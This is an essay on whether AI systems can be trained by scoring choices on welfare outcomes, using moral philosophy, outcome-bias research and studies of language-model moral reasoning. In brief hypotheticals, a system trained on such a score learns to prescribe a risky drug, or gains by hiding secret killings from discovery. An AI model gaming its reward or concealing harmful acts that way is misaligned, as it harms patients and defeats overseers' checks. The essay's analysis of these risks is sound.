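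Concluding from the evidence that hitting children is wrong also requires a principle, such as "it is wrong to hurt children without benefiting them". Almost everyone accepts that principle, so in practice the conclusion depends mostly on the evidence. Supporters of the outcome check are therefore right that better forecasts could resolve a moral dispute when people share a principle and disagree about the facts. Better forecasts would not help two people who expect the same results but disagree about what those results justify.

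### "Is", "ought" and the open question

David Hume made the underlying point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality describe how things are and then conclude how things ought to be, without explaining the step. A conclusion about what someone ought to do doesn't follow from purely factual premises. In the parent's argument, the principle supplies the moral premise that the conclusion needs.

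The word "ought" can hide this gap because people also use it for predictions. An essay in Boston Review gives the example that a stone "ought" to hit the ground in three seconds. This means only that it probably will, and implies no wrongdoing if it takes longer. A welfare forecaster can conclude in this sense that Bruno ought to be happier living with Ana, which is different from concluding that Ana ought to take him in.

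G. E. Moore went further in *Principia Ethica* (1903) with the open question argument. If "good" just meant "pleasant", asking "this is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But the question makes sense even to someone who understands both words. Moore thought the same was true of any natural property, roughly one that the sciences could study, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

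Someone can accept that moving in scores higher than the care home and still ask whether Ana should choose the option with the higher score. Chess leaves no such question open, because checkmate is by definition a win.

A common objection to Moore is that a question can be open even when two things are identical. People who knew the word "water" but no chemistry could wonder whether water was H₂O. Investigation might similarly show that goodness is some natural property. Railton proposes an identity of this kind when he explains a person's good in terms of what that person would want if fully informed. The objection succeeds against Moore's claim to have ruled out every such identity, but it doesn't establish one. Chemists also had an advantage in establishing theirs, because they could agree on which samples were water before they knew what water was made of.

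Someone who still agrees with Moore can make good use of an outcome check. Moore was a consequentialist who thought that the right act is the one that produces the most good, but that people recognize what is good by reflection and not by measurement. On this view, the check would show which option leads to less pain or closer friendships, but it would not show that these things are good, however accurate it became.

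### Whether observation can test a moral principle

Perhaps people can test moral principles by observing right and wrong directly. Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, imagines someone who turns a corner, sees children set fire to a cat, and sees at once that this is wrong. Harman accepts that this is an observation of a kind and that people can use such judgments to test their principles. Harman argues that it differs from a scientific observation in what explains it.

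A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of this thought includes a real proton that caused the trail, so the observation is evidence for the theory that predicted the proton. An observer who sees the children burning the cat thinks they are doing wrong. To explain this thought, we need to mention what the children did and the observer's hatred of cruelty. Adding that the act really is wrong seems to explain nothing further, so the thought is evidence about the observer's moral sensibility and not about morality.

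Harman also asks whether ethics might be more like mathematics, since nobody can observe the number 12 either. But physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, and Harman sees no similar need for moral principles.

If this argument is sound, it is a stronger objection to training on people's moral ratings than to the outcome check. A rater's verdict on the children would be evidence about the rater, while the outcome check can at least use a record of the cat's injuries. That record still doesn't show that an animal's suffering matters.

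Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that people often use moral facts to explain events. They say, for example, that Hitler did what he did because he was morally depraved. Sturgeon proposed testing whether a fact is relevant to an explanation by asking whether the same thing would have happened without it. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would not have ordered the murder of millions, so his depravity is relevant by this test.

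A critic can answer that this relies on the moral assumption that only a depraved person would give such an order. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) set out Sturgeon's response. He admits to using the assumption, and admits that if our moral assumptions were wildly mistaken, we might believe Hitler depraved when he wasn't. Likewise, if the theory behind the cloud chamber were wildly mistaken, the physicist might think "There goes a proton" when there was no proton. Scientists test a claim together with background assumptions, and Sturgeon sees no reason to forbid this in ethics.

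Philosophers have not settled this debate. Majors (2007) surveys it in *Moral explanation* and argues that some explanations require moral properties. Sinclair argues that we cannot use moral explanations to decide between expressivism and its rivals. Expressivism is the view that moral judgments express attitudes instead of describing facts. Harman did not conclude that morality is an illusion, and he later defended the view that moral facts reduce to natural ones.

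The outcome check faces much the same limit whether Harman or Sturgeon is right. If Harman is right, welfare records don't test basic moral principles at all, and if Sturgeon is right, they can test them only with the help of other moral assumptions. Suppose researchers found that a brutal school made its pupils happier for life. Someone who believes both that welfare settles what is right and that the school wronged its pupils would have to give up one of these beliefs, but the finding would not determine which.

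### Why a good choice can have a bad result

Even for a convinced consequentialist, the result of a choice can be a poor guide to whether the choice was right. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, describes a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for her patient John. Drug A would relieve his illness without fully curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which. Suppose that a complete cure is worth 100 to John, partial relief 90 and death 0.

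| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value | Chance of being the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0% |
| B | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Jill should clearly prescribe A, although she knows for certain that it is not the best drug for John.

The example shows why the choice of reward matters when a system is trained on outcomes. Suppose the system earns 1 point if its choice turns out to be the best available and 0 otherwise. Prescribing drug A would never earn a point, while prescribing B would earn half a point on average, so the system would learn to prescribe B despite the risk to patients' lives. If the reward were the patient's actual welfare, A would earn 90 every time and B would average 50, so the system would learn to prescribe A.

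In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) calculate expected value from the true probability of each outcome. In Jill's case, drug B either is the cure or isn't, so the true probability that it would save John is 1 or 0, and the drug with the highest expected value is the one with the best actual result. Expected value favours A only if the probabilities instead reflect Jill's evidence.

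Some consequentialists still judge a choice by its actual results. A compromise is that people ought to do what has the best actual results, but ought to try to do what has the best expected results. On that view, Jill acts wrongly even though she is trying to do what she ought to try to do. Other consequentialists judge choices by expected value because nobody can know all the actual consequences of an act. The philosopher Fred Feldman doubts that this makes utilitarianism any more practical. His doubt is reasonable, since comparing options by expected value requires a probability and a value for every possible outcome of each option.

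Actual results also don't show what would have happened under a different choice, and Ana's wouldn't either. Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, points out that only the act someone performs has actual consequences, so its consequences are trivially both the best and the worst. A useful standard has to refer to what the alternatives would have led to.

### Outcome bias

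People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died, although they knew everything that the physician had known. Across all the matched pairs, they rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time. Seven of the eight students who were asked afterwards whether outcomes should count said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

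Another of their experiments used gambles, where the decision maker had nothing more to find out. A man could choose a guaranteed $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

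Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.1 SD. Unlike the students, most of these participants thought outcomes should count. The few who disagreed still gave lower ratings after a death.

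The bias's effect on moral ratings in particular is less clear. Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported in 2010 that chance outcomes influence people's judgments of how ethical a decision is, but *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce the result.

Hindsight feedback risks outcome bias because the rater sees what happened before scoring the advice. But Baron and Hershey describe two good uses of outcomes. If a judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a disaster is some evidence of carelessness. And in a series of similar decisions, the results reveal the probabilities, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck reveals roughly how many are red.

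Training is a long series of this kind, so the bias may do less damage there. Suppose raters scored the bypass decision as Aiyer's participants did, and 8% of patients died. The average rating would be 0.92 × 1.81 + 0.08 × 0.45 = 1.70, so the operation would still look like a good choice. Raters would judge a physician unfairly when the patient died, but the learner would still get a reasonable lesson for the next patient. This depends on raters' scores rising and falling roughly in proportion to welfare, because averaging would not remove an overreaction to deaths.

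### Rewarding results or expectations

A designer who rewards actual results doesn't need a trusted forecaster, and luck in single outcomes averages out over enough cases that are similar in what the chooser could have known. If the training data marked John as a patient whom drug B cures, a system would learn to prescribe B for patients whom it cures, which doesn't help a doctor who can't identify them.

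Rewarding expected value at the time of choice gives Jill full credit for prescribing A, even with a single patient. But the credit is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. A system that supplied its own probabilities could get more reward by being too optimistic, as with foresight feedback, so a separate forecaster would have to supply them.

### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

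Even if expected value is the right standard, Jill need not calculate it before she prescribes. R. Eugene Bales argued in *Act-Utilitarianism* (1971) that a moral theory can state what makes acts right (a criterion of rightness) without giving a method for choosing them (a decision procedure). In investing, for example, the best shares to buy are those that will rise the most, but nobody can pick shares by following that advice. So the complaint that people cannot calculate consequences is an objection to consequentialism as a decision procedure, but not as a criterion of rightness.

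Railton developed the distinction in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). In one of his examples, Juan and his wife Linda live apart for work. When she seems low, he pays for an extra trip to see her, though the money could help dig a well in a drought-stricken village. If the well would have done more good, the trip was wrong by the consequentialist criterion. But Juan can't suspend his devotion for a weekend, and a devoted person may do more good over a lifetime than one who always calculates. Railton concludes that a consequentialist can have good reason to be the kind of person who sometimes does the wrong thing.

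Developers face a similar question when they decide what to score. If they score each act individually, training will tend to weaken dispositions like Juan's. They could instead score a whole policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation, by the total welfare it leads to. Card and Smith formulate rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best overall results, in this way, and they note that the formula closely resembles reinforcement learning. But Railton's argument relies on people being psychologically unable to turn devotion on and off as needed. A policy that made exceptions exactly when they did good would score higher than one of constant devotion, so a system that could reliably make such exceptions would have less reason than Juan to stay devoted.

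## The view that scoring by welfare leaves out part of morality

A system that broke promises exactly when this did the most good would satisfy many consequentialists. Other moral philosophers think it would be wrong to break some of those promises, even if the system's forecasts were perfect and nobody disputed its measure of welfare. Many of these critics are deontologists, who hold that people have duties and rights that do not depend on producing the best results. They agree that welfare matters but object to scoring choices by welfare alone.

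### Three cases

In the transplant case, a surgeon has five patients who will each die without a new organ, and a healthy patient whose organs would save them all. Suppose each survivor will live another 30 years at 7 points a year, or 210 points each, and nobody will ever find out where the organs came from.

Carla promised her dying friend Emil that she would spend one Sunday a month for a year looking after his grave. Emil has since died, and nobody else knows about the promise. Carla's year will score 6.8 if she keeps the promise and 7 if she goes hiking instead.

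A patient with six months to live asks a doctor about test results. If the doctor lies and says they look good, the patient will rate those months at 7 out of 10. If the doctor tells the truth, the patient will rate them at 4. Multiplying each rating by half a year gives 3.5 points for the lie and 2 for the truth.

| Act | Score for doing it | Score for not doing it | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
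| Killing the healthy patient | 1,050 | 210 | Her right not to be killed |
| Breaking the promise | 7 | 6.8 | What Carla owes Emil |
| Telling the lie | 3.5 | 2 | Honesty |

An outcome check would reward the killing, the broken promise and the lie. It would count the healthy patient's death as a loss of 210 points, the same as a death from organ failure, even though the surgeon would be killing her.

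Emil adds nothing to either total because he has no years left to score. Carla's guilt could change the result if it were strong enough to bring her year below 6.8. But then the check would favour keeping a promise only if the person who made it would feel bad about breaking it, so the people who care least about their promises would be the freest to break them.

Hindsight feedback would also fail to detect the lie, as it did with the false claim about the dishwasher, because the patient never discovers it. A patient who knew the truth might have reconciled with someone or written a will, but one who expects to live for years can't take that into account in their rating.

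A total also doesn't show how welfare is distributed. As Card and Smith point out, any function that turns many people's welfare into one number will treat some very different distributions as equal. For example, two sisters with welfare levels of 10 and 4 have the same total as two sisters with 7 each. Giving extra weight to the worse off would favour the equal pair, but fairness can also depend on history. If one sister did all the work that produced the gains, the designer would have to judge what she deserves before choosing the weights.

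Special obligations cause a different problem. Suppose Ana can spend her one free afternoon a week with Bruno, which would add 0.4 points to his welfare for the year, or with a lonely stranger, which would add 0.6. If everyone's welfare has equal weight, she should visit the stranger. *Expected Utilitarianism* notes that any theory valuing everyone's good impartially cannot justify duties such as those of parents to their children. Giving Bruno more weight would fix Ana's case, but the weights would have to change with the person choosing, because the stranger's daughter should presumably give more weight to her own father.

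### Side constraints

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known account of rights that explains the transplant case. He argued that respect for individual rights is the main standard for judging what a state does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. He treated these rights as side constraints, which limit how any goal may be pursued.

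A side constraint differs from the goal of minimizing rights violations. Suppose that unless you kill one innocent person, someone else will kill two. If the goal is to minimize killings of innocent people, you should kill the one. Nozick called this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. If the right to life is a side constraint, you may not kill the one, even though two others will then be killed.

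Philosophers call the goal of reducing total rights violations agent-neutral because everyone has the same aim. The constraint against violating rights is agent-relative because each person's aim is to avoid violating rights themselves.

According to Essential Scholars (2022), Nozick argues that people give their lives meaning by shaping them to an overall plan, and that side constraints protect their capacity to make such plans and act on them. The surgeon would use the healthy patient's life for other people's ends. Anderson and colleagues' wellbeing mode respects the same capacity more mildly, since users must opt into it and can always overrule it.

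One objection is that the five patients also have plans. If the capacity to shape one's life is so valuable, it seems strange to forbid an act that would preserve it in more people. Card and Smith count the difficulty of justifying particular constraints among the main challenges to deontology. Nozick's defenders can answer that respecting people is different from producing as much respect as possible, but this mostly restates the view.

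### Counting violations as bad outcomes

A supporter of the outcome check could try to include rights in the outcomes. Philosophers call this consequentializing a theory. James Dreier, quoted in Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011), describes the basic method as taking whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory and building them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, then a broken promise counts as a bad result, along with any unhappiness it causes.

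The scoring formula could represent this as a penalty for each violation. The surgeon's killing gains 840 points, so a penalty of 5,000 would rule it out. But if one healthy patient's organs could save 25 people, the gain would be 5,040, and the formula would favor killing. For an absolute ban, Dreier gives violations priority over everything else, so the scorer compares violations first and considers welfare only when they are equal.

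Even an infinite penalty doesn't produce a side constraint, because killing one person to prevent two murders still means fewer violations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives an example in which Abe could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Most people think he shouldn't, although two broken promises are worse than one. Consequentializers therefore usually let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is choosing. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his word above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs. Douglas Portmore connects this ranking with reasons for preferring outcomes, and holds that people may always do the act whose outcome they have most reason to prefer.

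The ranking can also leave people some freedom. Suppose you have two painkillers and need both to relieve your own pain, while two strangers in similar pain need only one each, and each person's relief is worth 1 point. "Schefflerian utilitarianism" uses two totals. One counts only other people's welfare, and the other counts everyone's but multiplies yours by ten. An act is permissible unless some alternative scores higher on both totals. Giving the pills away wins by 2 to 0 on the first total, and keeping them wins by 10 to 2 on the second, so you may do either. This result is sensible, although the number ten looks arbitrary, as noted in the encyclopedia.

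Brown argues that some moral theories cannot be treated this way at all. By his definition, consequentialism requires a single ranking of possible worlds, and the right options in any choice are those that rank highest. This definition has three implications, each of which conflicts with at least one familiar kind of theory.

First, which world is right to choose can't depend on who is choosing. Imagine one world in which only Abe violates a right and another in which only Bert does. If rights are side constraints, each ought to choose the world where the other is the violator. No single ranking of the two worlds makes both choices right. Brown considers giving each person a separate ranking, but concludes that there would then be many things to maximize instead of one good that everyone ought to maximize.

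Second, consequentialism always makes at least one option right, because something always ranks highest in a finite list. Under a theory that absolutely forbids violating rights, a person has no right option if every available act violates someone's rights. Dreier accepts that consequentialism can't reproduce such dilemmas, but replies that a theory containing them isn't plausible.

Third, if one option is right and another is wrong, the wrong option can't become right in a different choice where both are still available. Brown's counterexample is a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the highest available welfare:

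| Available totals | Minimum for a right act | Right options |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 100, 120 | 96 | 100 and 120 |
| 60, 80, 100 | 80 | 80 and 100 |

The option worth 80 is wrong in the first choice and right in the second, although the option worth 100 is available in both, so the two judgments can't both follow from a fixed ranking.

Philosophers still dispute these limits. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard argues against Brown and others that a consequentialist theory with agent-neutral value can include agent-centred constraints.

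The limit on agent-relative theories matters less for training than for philosophy. A reward applies to one learning system, so a designer can penalize that system's own violations and ignore everyone else's. Deciding what counts as a violation is much harder. One general method for consequentializing ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of the impermissible alternatives. This guarantees the right verdicts, but someone must first determine which acts are permissible.

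The same difficulty arises with a single penalty. A hospital record can show that a patient died during surgery, but whether the surgeon violated a right depends on what the patient consented to and what the surgeon was trying to do. Someone also has to decide whether Carla's promise still binds her if Emil once told her not to bother. Some violations are obvious, but disputed cases require a moral judgment before anyone can calculate the score, and the outcome check was supposed to replace that judgment.

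Consequentializing can still help when the verdicts are known. The philosopher Seth Lazar uses it to extend a deontological theory to uncertain situations. He takes the theory's verdicts for cases where all the facts are known, represents them as a ranking, and then applies the usual mathematics of decisions under risk.

### Filtering the options first

Another repair leaves the welfare score alone and restricts what it may choose from. Card and Smith describe deontological theories as constraints on the set of available actions or policies. In symbols, if A is the set of all options and P is the set of permissible ones, the system chooses

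the a in P with the highest score(a), instead of the a in A with the highest score(a)

For the surgeon, the filter would remove killing, and the score would compare the remaining options, such as searching for donors or trying other treatments. Killing would stay excluded however large the gain in welfare. *Expected Utilitarianism* also suggests that constraining what an AI may do could be a simpler remedy than perfecting its goal.

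Engineers already have tools for putting moral constraints on a system. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, list several, including shielding, which blocks unsafe actions while a system is still learning. Other methods limit the average amount of harm a system may cause, so they still allow some violations. Shielding is closer to Nozick's idea of a side constraint, because a side constraint against murder rules out every murder.

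Filters work better against killing than against breaking promises. If Carla found an injured stranger on the way to the cemetery, almost everyone would want her to help, even if she missed her Sunday visit to Emil's grave. A filter against breaking promises would need an exception for this case and many others. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) gives two examples of rules that fail in unforeseen situations. A ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance. A robot that must never let a human come to harm might stop someone from performing an emergency tracheostomy, because cutting a person's throat open looks like an attack.

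Risk makes it hard to decide which acts the filter should block. Any operation might kill the patient, so a filter that blocked every act with a chance of causing death would end surgery. A limit of 1% would allow a 0.9% risk, but a system that took that risk with each of a thousand patients would cause about nine deaths. Some philosophers argue that a strict ban on causing harm would forbid almost everything, since nearly every act eventually leads to some harm.

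Filtering is still the most useful repair for an outcome check, even though the filter has to come from somewhere other than the check, because it limits the check to questions that evidence about welfare can help answer. Ana could take Bruno in or find him a good care home. A reasonable filter would allow both, and evidence about welfare can help show which would be better for the two of them.

### Letting moral theories vote

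A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right could take several into account. The simplest method multiplies each theory's score for an option by the designer's credence, or degree of belief, in that theory and adds the results. But this requires a common scale, and nobody knows how many points of welfare equal one broken promise. If one theory's scores run from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 10 million, the second will dominate the total even at a tiny credence.

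*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) was an early attempt to solve this in reinforcement learning. Ecoffet and Lehman wanted a theory's influence to depend on its credence, not on the size of its numbers, so they turned the decision into a vote. They tested two voting methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes.

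In one version, the system can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Suppose five people are on the main track. The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed, while the deontological score counts only harm that the system itself causes and penalizes pushing the man much more than diverting the trolley.

In Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes, and a separate learner casts them to get the best results by that theory's standards. Credence in the theory then scales its votes. Each learner learns to cast all its votes for its theory's favourite option or against the rival theory's favourite, so a bare majority of credence is enough to win. The system pushes the man at 51% credence in utilitarianism and does nothing at 49%. Apart from small artifacts of training, it never diverts the trolley, although neither theory ranks that option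 last.

Variance voting prevents this kind of tactical voting. It takes each theory's scores, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, so that every theory's scores have the same spread. For this one decision, the averages are −2.67 for utilitarianism and −1.67 for deontology, and both standard deviations are about 1.70. With a credence of 50% in each theory, the vote goes as follows:

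| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Divert towards two | −2 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

Diverting the trolley wins, and it would win at any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 75%.

Variance voting has its own flaw, because an option that neither theory favours can change the result. Suppose the choice is between diverting the trolley towards one person and letting it hit five, with 60% credence in utilitarianism. Diverting wins. Now add a "doomsday" button, which Ecoffet and Lehman score at −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. The −300 widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that, after rescaling, the difference between one victim and five almost disappears. Doing nothing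 now wins, and diverting would win only if credence in utilitarianism were at least about 89%.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every deterministic voting system has at least one of three defects: irrelevant options can change the result, the system can pick an option when every voter prefers another, or one voter dictates the result.

Later work covers more theories and more realistic conditions. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) developed a method for judging sequences of actions under several moral theories, and tried it on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. Dubey and colleagues prompt a language model to assess actions from five ethical perspectives, including care ethics and social justice. They combine the assessments into a reward, giving less weight to perspectives that conflict strongly with the others.

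Szabo and Modgil want credences to depend on the situation. They argue that consequentialist verdicts should count for less where effects are hard to predict, and they apply this reduction separately to each option. In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need. The robot predicts a long blockade and calculates that saving the insulin will save more lives, but a more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon.

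Giving a theory less weight when an option's effects are uncertain can favour an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose option X scores 10 on utilitarianism and 2 on deontology, while option Y scores 9 and 1. Both theories favour X. But if X's effects are so uncertain that utilitarianism gets 10% of the weight for X, against 50% for Y, then X scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and Y scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can contradict unanimous theories in this way. They see this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They do not necessarily consider it a fault. A consequentialist would probably prefer to include the uncertainty in the forecast, which would lower confidence in X's benefits without changing utilitarianism's weight.

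Voting solves only part of the problem for an outcome check. Welfare evidence can inform the utilitarian's votes, but the deontologist's votes need another source. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the deontologist's scores by hand, and Dubey and colleagues have a language model produce them.

### How consequentialists reply

Many consequentialists would deny that their theory recommends the killing, because surgeons who killed patients for organs would sooner or later get caught, and people would then stay away from hospitals. Teaching notes from Pomona College make a similar point about a sheriff who could prevent ten deaths in a riot by executing an innocent man. The execution could have many other consequences, which might outweigh the ten lives.

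This is true of real hospitals, and a good forecast would include it. But the wrongness of the killing then depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose the killing adds 840 points and a scandal would subtract 10,000. The killing then raises the expected score whenever the chance of discovery is below 8.4%. A system trained on such a score could score higher by killing less often, but also by hiding the killings better.

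Consequentialists can also argue that rights and special duties are justified by their results. A post on Crooked Timber (2003) argues that most people, if they didn't know who they would be, would prefer a world where parents pay special attention to their own children to one where everybody impartially maximizes happiness. The post treats the transplant case similarly, and suggests that our sense that the doctor acts wrongly is only as strong as our wish not to live in a world where doctors do such things. The argument works well for parents but is less convincing for the doctor, because someone who knew only that they would be one of the six patients would have a five in six chance of being saved by the killing.

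Rule consequentialists have a stronger answer, because they ask what would happen if nearly everyone accepted a rule. If everyone accepted that surgeons may kill in secret, people would know about the practice and be afraid to see a doctor. *Expected Utilitarianism* repeats the usual objection that, when breaking a rule would do more good, someone who still follows it is worshipping the rule, and someone who breaks it is judging single acts again. A rule consequentialist can accept the charge of rule worship. But an outcome check built on this view would have to predict life in a society that accepts different rules, which is much harder than predicting what happens to six patients.

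The most modest reply is that the check need not settle all of ethics. When a health service decides which of two treatments to fund, or a daughter chooses between two decent arrangements for her father, they mostly want to know how people would fare. Deontologists care about welfare too. Someone still has to judge whether a right or promise is at stake, but that is often easier than ranking the options.

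### Which theories language models follow

How much of this debate developers need to settle depends partly on how models already reason. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave 640 trolley problems to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers. In each problem, a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, which varied in size, age, gender, fitness and social status. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons in each answer into 16 types, half consequentialist and half deontological.

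The researchers subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones, giving a score from −1 (entirely deontological) to +1 (entirely consequentialist). Models that reasoned before choosing averaged +0.05, and models that chose first and explained afterwards averaged +0.23. According to the abstract, reasoning before a choice tends to favour deontological principles, but +0.05 is close to an even split. The dilemma's topic made a larger difference than whether models reasoned or chose first. When models reasoned first, dilemmas about age averaged +0.36 and dilemmas about gender −0.14.

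| | Reasons first | Chooses first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons (−1 to +1) | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| Saves the larger group | 79% | 64% |

Models that reasoned first gave fewer consequentialist reasons but more often made the choice that saved more lives. This may partly be because Samway and colleagues classify "save the vulnerable" and treating all lives as equal as deontological reasons, although a consequentialist could give either. Training also affected the reasons models gave. Five of six models trained to reason at length gave more consequentialist reasons than their closest ordinary counterparts, while three of four models gave fewer after further training on human preferences.

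Researchers can also train a model to follow a named theory. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to reason through 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude answered each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist (who asks what the choice would show about one's character). The paper uses Claude's choices as the correct answers. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. The utilitarian answer is to kill him, and the other two are to refuse.

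An and Du then trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 119 of the dilemmas where the theories disagreed. The reward was +3 for matching the chosen theory's label, −1 for a mismatch and −3 for an unclear answer. Each of the theory's keywords in the reasoning added 0.3, up to a total of 2 points. A wrong answer with seven keywords could still score +1, though a right one always scored more.

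On 50 new dilemmas, the utilitarian copy's alignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.96 and the deontological copy's from 0.21 to 0.66. The virtue ethics copy started at 0.59 and never improved. These scores are less impressive than they look because they measure how strongly the model leaned towards one theory compared with the other two, so 0.96 doesn't mean 96% correct answers. An and Du also report each copy's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which favours scores that were high by chance. The deontological copy's score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

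The utilitarian copy's training contained no information about anyone's welfare. The reward measured agreement with what Claude thought a utilitarian would choose, so if Claude was wrong about the soldier, the copy learned the mistake.

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) tested whether models keep their moral training under pressure to abandon it. Singh trained three models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. One version of the training added a reward for moral actions to the game's payoffs. Another added a score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the model's moral reasoning, including its consistency with deontology, but nobody had checked those scores against human judgments.

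Both versions made the largest model (27 billion parameters) much better at resisting instructions to drop its ethics, while random rewards did not. But its accuracy on 200 questions about everyday morality and duties fell from 78% to 66.5% in both versions. Its accuracy was 77.5% after training on the game's payoffs alone, so the moral rewards probably caused the drop. The two smaller models' accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

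## Which measure of welfare the check would use

A filter can narrow Ana's choice to two decent arrangements for her father, but comparing them still requires numbers for how well each life goes. The examples so far have simply supplied these numbers. A real outcome check would have to measure welfare, and the right way to do that depends on what welfare is.

### Pleasure, satisfied desires and objective goods

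Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Nozick attacked this view in the same 1974 book that defends side constraints. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do these things as well as experience doing them. If they are right, two lives can feel exactly the same and still differ in how well they go.

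Hedonists answer that people may refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because they dislike giving up the life they have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along, and nearly half chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument, but the others would still give up a familiar life because it wasn't real.

On the desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. This explains why people refuse the machine, since someone who wants to write a novel would not actually write one in the tank. The theory could also change the verdict on Carla's promise. Emil wanted someone to look after his grave. Desire theorists disagree about whether fulfilling a person's wish after their death can add to their welfare, but if it can, the score should count Carla's visits as a benefit to Emil.

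The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum object that people with low expectations learn to want little. Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers called their health poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Her employers never offered her the better-paid work that men did, and she accepted this as the way things were.

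Adaptation is a problem for hedonism too, because resigned people may feel less unhappy. A system that lowered people's expectations could therefore raise scores without improving anything else. But some adaptation is real recovery. Someone who loses a leg, takes up swimming and feels content again may be right that life is going well. Someone who has given up hoping for more could give the same satisfaction score, so the score can't be used to tell the two apart.

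Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Nussbaum's version lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's surroundings. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves both eat nothing, but only the one fasting could have eaten. An outcome check that recorded only what people ate would treat them as equally badly off.

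Critics of list theories usually object that someone has to decide what goes on the list, and that a person could have everything on it and still find life empty. Anderson and colleagues, who want AI trained for long-term wellbeing, avoid committing to any of these theories.

### What researchers measure

| Measure | How researchers get it | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | Ask how people feel now or felt yesterday | Pleasure |
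| Life satisfaction | Ask people to rate their life as a whole | None exactly |
| Choices | Look at what people pay for, or ask what they would pay | Satisfied desires |
| Health-adjusted years | Weight each year of life by the person's health | One objective good, weighted by preferences |
| Capability lists | Record several indicators separately | Objective goods |

Mood and satisfaction can differ. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a woman in labour, who may be in severe pain and extremely happy. A measure of pain would rank that day among the worst of her life.

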